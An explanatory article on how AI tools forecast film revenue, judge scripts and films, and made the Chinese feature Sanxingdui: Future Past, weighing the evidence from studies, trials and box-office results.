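Film companies use AI systems to forecast how much a film will earn, and a few have begun to make whole films with them. Both uses can be tested against ticket sales, which an AI model acting as a judge cannot inflate. But ticket sales depend on much more than the film, so a system can predict them without understanding the film, and a film can flop for reasons unrelated to the system that helped to make it.

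### What forecasting tools take in

Cinelytic, one of the best-known forecasting tools, works mainly from facts about a project. According to the company that sells it, the Cinelytic Group (2026), these include the production budget, genre, cast and leading creative staff, franchise value, the size and timing of the release, and formats such as IMAX. *AI at the greenlight* (Zalipour, 2026) reports that Warner Bros. agreed in 2020 to use the tool to help plan budgets and releases.

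A much simplified version shows why such a forecast need not involve understanding a film. Suppose a tool has learned this formula from past releases:

forecast = 2 × budget × star factor × season factor

With a budget of $50 million, a factor of 1.3 for the star and a factor of 1.2 for the summer release, the forecast is $156 million. Replacing the script with one in which nothing happens would not change the forecast. Real tools use far more factors, but the same is true of any tool that doesn't take the script as an input.

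The forecast could still be fairly good. Expensive films usually get wide releases and heavy advertising, which sell tickets whether or not the film is good. The budget and cast also let the tool benefit from other people's judgement of the script without making its own, since studios rarely spend $200 million on a story that nobody there likes, and stars can turn down weak parts.

Users of Cinelytic can also swap the lead actor and see how the projected revenue changes. Predicting the effect of a swap is harder than forecasting revenue, because films with big stars also tend to get more advertising. A tool that has learned only from past results may attribute to the star revenue that the advertising brought in. It would then forecast ordinary films well but still give bad advice about recasting.

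Other tools process the script itself. ScriptBook's developers trained their software on more than 6,500 screenplays with known box-office results. Largo.ai, a Swiss system, produces charts of a script's genres, likely audience, similar films and expected revenue. Zalipour saw its reports on *Come Together*, a drama she co-wrote about a Syrian surgeon with post-traumatic stress disorder who moves to New Zealand.

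Some of the results made sense to the writers and producers. The software compared the script with serious dramas such as *Ida* and flagged a longer first act than usual, which the writers had intended. Other results were odd, such as scores of 14% for horror and 6% for science fiction, although the story contains neither. For three New Zealand characters who behave in racist ways, the software proposed Pacific Island and American actors, apparently because of their looks and build. The team did not change the script.

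Zalipour suspects that the software mistook emotional tension for horror and poetic imagery for science fiction. She may be right, but the genre figures add up to about 170%, so they are not shares of the story. A horror score of 14% could just mean that a few horror fans might like the film. The example also covers only one script, assessed by one of its writers, and the system predates the current generation of language models.

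### Cinelytic's claim of 88% accuracy

In April 2026 the Cinelytic Group announced a new version and claimed that it forecasts revenue in 80 territories with "over 88% accuracy at the individual title level", even at the start of a film's development. The announcement does not define accuracy or describe the films in the test.

The figure could mean that the average error is 12%, so a film forecast to earn $100 million would typically earn between $88 million and $112 million. It could also mean that 88% of films fall within some range of their forecasts, which is a much stronger result if the range is 10% than if it is 50%. Or it could mean that the tool sorts 88% of films correctly into hits and flops. That may be hardly better than calling every film a flop, which would be right 80% of the time in a set of films where 80% lose money.

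To check the claim, an outsider would need the company to fix a list of films in advance and provide a dated forecast and the eventual result for each, including the failures. The outsider should also compare the tool's forecasts with a simple estimate, such as the average takings of earlier films with similar budgets.

Studios often decide how many cinemas will show a film only after seeing the finished version. If the company tested its tool with the actual number of cinemas, the tool had information that nobody has at the start of development, including a strong hint about how good the studio thought the film was. Zalipour mentions a 2020 academic model with a reported accuracy of over 85% in the Chinese market, but notes that such models may not work well in other markets.

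### Predicting hits from a description

Language models can use a written description of a film as well as its budget and cast. In *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025), Agah, Kim and colleagues at Comcast, an American media company, tested whether this helps to find future hits. They wanted to help Comcast's editors decide which new films to promote. They asked Meta's Llama models to rank lists of new films by expected popularity. The films came out 6 to 12 months after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results, although they may have learned from early publicity.

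The researchers used two baselines, the first of which was a random order. The second used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to turn each film's description into a list of numbers, then ranked a new film higher the closer its numbers were to the average for the 100 most popular titles of the preceding weeks. This method rests on the assumption that the next hits will resemble the current ones. The BERT baseline put the most popular film first twice as often as the random order did.

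The table shows how the largest Llama model compared with the BERT baseline, which always had the full description.

| Information given to the Llama model | Most popular film ranked first | Share of the true top three found |
|---|---|---|
| Genre only | −80% | −17% |
| Synopsis only | −25% | +19% |
| Genre, synopsis, age rating, character types, mood and era | −17% | +8% |
| All of these plus cast, crew and awards | +28% | +31% |

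These are relative changes, and the study does not give the underlying rates. If each list had ten films, a random order would put the right one first 10% of the time, the baseline would do so 20% of the time, and the best Llama model about 26%.

The model improved most when it had the cast, crew and awards. These are facts about people's reputations, which help with prediction but can also mislead a judge. The synopsis result is more interesting because the model found more of the top three from the plot alone than the baseline did from all the data. It may have recognised which stories appeal to people, or only which subjects do.

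Agah and colleagues also used "hit" narrowly, to mean popularity on Comcast's own platform, where a film's position on the menu can affect how many people watch it. They did not compare the models with the editors the models were meant to help.

### Quilty's scores and Sony's forecasts

Quilty, a tool that went on sale in April 2026, analyses a script for $49.99. It combines ratings for story, commercial viability, cultural resonance and ease of production into one score. TheWrap, a Hollywood news site, tried it on the scripts of four films that had already come out:

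| Script | Quilty score | Actual budget | Actual takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | $15 million | $2.3 million |
| *Barbie* | 70 | $130–145 million | $1.44 billion |
| *Sinners* | 69 | $100 million | $369 million |
| *Die Hard* | 63 | $28 million | over $140 million |

The tool gave its highest score to *Christy*, the only flop among the four scripts in the trial. This is weak evidence against the tool, because a random ranking would put *Christy* first one time in four. TheWrap also had no strict method for choosing the films and included *Christy* because it had failed. The top three scores were within two points of each other, so a second run might have put them in a different order.

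A script loses points for being hard to produce, so the overall score is not a forecast of revenue either. The scores for commercial viability are a fairer comparison, and *Christy* got 61 and *Barbie* 57. But *Barbie* succeeded partly because of things that were not in the script, including its sets and marketing. *Die Hard* was at a further disadvantage because Quilty assumed that each film would come out in 2027 or 2028.

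Quilty's comments on *Sinners*, whose script won an Oscar, are harder to excuse. They praised the script's thematic depth but also complained of "clunky dialogue" and compared the script to a poor imitation of Tarantino. An editor at TheWrap took this as proof that AI has trouble understanding the creative process, though he knew about the Oscar when he read the comments. The insult also came from a section titled "Brutally Honest Review", which may call for harshness whatever the script is like.

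According to one of Quilty's founders, the tool removes identifying details so that a film's reputation cannot affect its score. If that worked, the trial at least tested how the tool responded to the scripts. A tool that recognised *Barbie* and used its known takings would have done better, but its result would have been weaker evidence that it could judge a script.

Studios' own forecasts are a useful comparison, and they are often badly wrong. The film-industry analyst Stephen Follows examined 35 forecasts that Sony's finance staff had prepared to help the studio decide whether to make each film. Hackers leaked them about a decade ago. Only 7 of the 35 were within 20% of what the film took, and 4 were within 10%. The typical miss was 43%. Sony approved *The Brothers Grimsby* on a forecast of $75 million, but it took $6.9 million, while *American Hustle* was forecast to take $65 million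 and took $150 million.

Sony's staff based their forecasts on similar films and on the value they assigned to the people involved. For the same *Steve Jobs* script, they forecast $75 million in the US with David Fincher directing Christian Bale, but $60 million with Danny Boyle directing him.

Of the 35 films, 24 took less than forecast, and all 35 together took $2.39 billion instead of the forecast $2.95 billion. This may be partly because studios make the films with promising forecasts, and some forecasts look promising only because they are too high, just as the top score among 100 drafts is partly due to error. But executives also changed the numbers on purpose. When one project did not look profitable enough, Amy Pascal, Sony's film chief, asked what numbers they needed to put in to make it work.

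Sony's record is therefore a low standard. A tool might beat it just by avoiding wishful thinking, without any insight into films. Cinelytic's claimed average error of 12% at the development stage would be remarkable. Even the forecasts that trade papers publish shortly before a film opens typically miss by about 20%, according to Follows.

In the leaked forecasts, professionals who had made films for decades were often wrong by half, so one misjudged flop in the Quilty trial is weak evidence against the tool.

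### Whether models have taste in films

The study by Jee and Shaw tested whether eight language models from four companies preferred good films to profitable ones, which might seem like taste. It measured acclaim and revenue separately for 200 films, and each model chose between two films 20,000 times. The table shows how often the models chose a film only on the critics' list over one only on the box-office list.

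| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70.3% | 87.8% |
| Mistral | 77.1% | 84.1% |
| Alibaba | 66.3% | 79.7% |
| Anthropic | 65.6% | 77.7% |

Across all the models, the favourites included *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather* and *Pather Panchali*, and the films near the bottom included *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie*. The larger models chose the less profitable film about four times out of five, so their preferences would be very poor box-office forecasts.

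If the models were just naming the films they had seen mentioned most, they would have favoured the box-office films, which attract far more votes and discussion. They did the opposite, so what people wrote about the films must have mattered as well as how much they wrote. The models' preferences were also fairly consistent. A model that prefers film A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Random choices would break this rule in 25% of groups of three films, while the models broke it in 4% to 13%.

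But the models received only each film's title and year, so their preferences had to come from what they had learned in training, which for most of these films means reviews, lists and essays. The experiment therefore cannot show that a model responds to a film's qualities. Jee and Shaw do not claim that it does, and describe their result as a pattern in the outputs.

One exception was *Twenty Years Later*, a Brazilian film from the critics' list that finished near the bottom with *Cars 2*. This suggests that the rankings depend heavily on what the models had read, as they may not have connected the English title with the praise the film has received. If the film ranked higher under its Portuguese title, the preference would clearly come from its reputation.

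The models' preferences may reflect the opinions of ordinary viewers as well as critics. A film's IMDb user rating was the best single predictor of how much the models preferred it. Among films from the same era with the same rating and number of votes, the models still ranked those on the critics' list higher than those on the box-office list, by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with about 1.0 without these adjustments. Critics' approval therefore seems to matter in addition to user ratings.

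People can get their tastes from critics too. A film student may rank *Pather Panchali* above *Cars 2* before she has seen either, but she can then watch both and change her mind. Taste in this sense is a judgement that responds to the work, so a model would have to judge the work itself to show that it has taste.

The models seem to distinguish between kinds of success. When Jee and Shaw asked the four larger models which film they would recommend to a general audience, rather than which they preferred, the rankings changed a great deal. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, rankings from different wordings of the preference question agreed at about 0.85, but the recommendations agreed with the preferences at only about 0.3. The rankings do not show whether the public would enjoy the recommended films.

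### Emotions and mental states in film clips

To predict an audience's response from the film itself, a model would have to work out what viewers feel as they watch. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can do this. They used 550 short clips that people had rated for 80 emotions, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate the ratings from the clips.

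For individual clips, Gemini's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.37 on average. Two groups of people agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.31. Each group had only two people for each emotion, and averages of two people are unreliable, so this does not show that Gemini judges feelings better than a person does.

A more demanding test compared how the clips relate to one another. The researchers made one map from people's ratings and another from Gemini's, with clips rated as causing similar feelings placed close together. They then removed the labels and had software match the maps by shape alone. It matched 2.4% of the clips correctly, compared with 16.4% for maps from two groups of people and about 1% for shuffled ratings. When a match only had to be in the right one of ten broad categories, the figures were 50.5% for Gemini, 66.2% for people and about 18% for shuffled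 ratings.

Gemini could tell a frightening clip from an adorable one, but it was poor at telling frightening clips apart. It did best when a single image was enough, such as two small dogs at play or an incision in an eyelid. It did badly when the meaning depended on what happened next. In one clip, a man kisses a pregnant woman's neck and then repeatedly pushes her against a wall. The participants reported negative emotions, while Gemini's estimates were high for "romantic" and "sexy". In another set of clips, a player tries to high-five a teammate who ignores him. People found this awkward, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration.

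These mistakes matter for films, which depend on context far more than clips do. A kiss in the last scene can be touching or horrible depending on what a character learned an hour earlier.

In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), participants watched three animated films or excerpts, 3 to 10 minutes long, and used a joystick to rate them continuously. One group rated how positive or negative each moment felt, and another rated how strongly they perceived the characters' mental states. Three small open models rated frames from the same films.

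The models' ratings had an average correlation with people's ratings of 0.43 for emotional tone and 0.27 for mental states. Squared, these correlations mean that the models' ratings account for roughly 19% and 7% of the variation in people's ratings. The models agreed more with one another than with people, so agreement among several models is poor evidence that they are right about an audience.

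The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because each received a single still frame at a time while the people watched the film play. Huang and colleagues therefore added short descriptions of earlier frames. This often helped two of the models, but it once made Gemma 3 perform much worse, apparently because it overinterpreted some ambiguous early scenes. Larger models that process whole films with sound may do considerably better.

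### The reception of *Sanxingdui: Future Past*

Film companies have also tested AI on paying audiences. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a Chinese science-fiction film of about 100 minutes, opened on 23 October 2026 with more than 10,000 screenings. When the film got its release permit in April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the producer, Bona Film Group, had made the images with ByteDance's AI tools under human creative direction. In the story, letting algorithms make people's decisions has led to disaster, and the only hope lies in ancient bronzes from the Sanxingdui archaeological site.

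City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences* reports that viewers filled 1.1% of the seats on the opening day, about one person per screening, and that the film took in 1.18 million yuan in its first four days. The total reached 1.42 million yuan by 29 October, according to Global Times, and 1.9 million yuan (about $280,000) after a month, according to The Economist, as cited in Realtid's *AI-film släpptes på bio*.

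Sources disagree about the cost. Bona put it at more than 10 million yuan, or $1.5 million. The South China Morning Post reported a cost of tens of millions, as summarised in Freedom Bunker's *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Feature Film Flops At Box Office* (2026). Takings of 1.9 million would be 19% of a 10-million budget but about 6% of a 30-million one. The film lost money on either figure, even before cinemas took their share.

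Viewers on Douban, a Chinese review site, complained that the characters' appearance kept changing, that their lips did not match their words and that the story was disjointed. Others disliked the rapid cuts and unnatural faces. Some praised the visuals and the music.

The low takings had other possible causes. The film had no stars, it opened in a quiet period, and cinema takings in China had already fallen by nearly 30% in the first ten months of the year. People in China can also watch huge numbers of AI-generated dramas free on their phones. In CNA's *China's first AI film hits cinemas but ticket sales lag*, one viewer at a free preview said she would not have paid for a ticket.

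A handmade animation called *Niu Lai* did far better in the same market. A mother and son made it over five years for less than 100,000 yuan, and it took in more than 64 million. Its modelling was crude and its plot simple, but the story of how they made it moved people, and many paid to see the film because of that story. A system that judged *Niu Lai* only by its images and script would have had little chance of predicting its success.

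### Why a flop says little about a model's understanding

The opening-day figures show that few people expected to enjoy an AI-generated film enough to pay for it. They are very weak evidence of whether the film was good, because nearly everyone who stayed away had not seen it. The complaints from people who did see it are better evidence of its quality, but they do not show whose judgement was at fault.

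Nearly 100 people worked on the film for more than two years, and they made most of the decisions. Global Times' *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* describes 17 specialised functions, including directing, lighting and editing. The team generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images and made more than 100 versions of the whole film. Reviewers checked it frame by frame, so people had approved any dull scenes that remained.

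Who wrote the story is less clear. The producers describe screenwriting as one of the human roles, but according to the Greek news site Enikos, the Guardian reported that Bona used its own AI tool, Bowen, for the script. Some of the dialogue's faults may therefore come from a language model. The disjointed plot may have more to do with the order of work. The Chinese newspaper People's Daily says the producers assembled AI-generated sequences first and then built a story around them. Even a good screenwriter would struggle to connect scenes that nobody had planned to fit together.

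The changing faces and mismatched lips, by contrast, come from the video tools. They show that the tools, at least in the versions Bona used, could not reliably keep a character the same from shot to shot. This is a failure of craft, and it does not show that the tools failed to understand success, just as a hit would not have shown that they understood it. Their task was to turn descriptions and pictures into moving images, and nobody used them to judge whether a scene worked.

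Other AI productions leave the same uncertainty. *The Reunion Journey*, an animation about two panda siblings, had reached Chinese cinemas by December 2025, so *Sanxingdui* was not the first film of its kind. MGR Online's *ภาพยนตร์แอนิเมชันที่สร้างด้วย AI ทั้งกระบวนการเรื่องแรกของจีน เข้าฉายแล้ว* quotes a viewer who was impressed by the animation's realism, but the report comes from China Media Group, which co-produced the film. In October 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI released a seven-minute episode of an AI-generated *Odyssey*, and critics attacked its visuals and storytelling.

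*The Last Screenwriter* (2024) comes closer to testing a model's storytelling, because the Swiss director Peter Luisi had ChatGPT write the script and people filmed it. His only contribution as a screenwriter was meant to be a one-sentence request for a plot about a screenwriter who realises that AI writes better than he does. A London cinema cancelled its screening after 200 online complaints, according to Time Out's *‘It was an experiment I couldn’t resist’*. The complainants objected to the use of AI and had not seen the film, so their reaction is not evidence about the script.

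Bona's discarded versions would allow a better test than its takings. A model could choose the best of the 100 or so versions of *Sanxingdui* and explain its choice. Test audiences could then compare that version with the one people chose and a random one, without knowing which was which. If audiences preferred the model's choice, the model would have shown some ability to recognise what they like, even if every version was poor.
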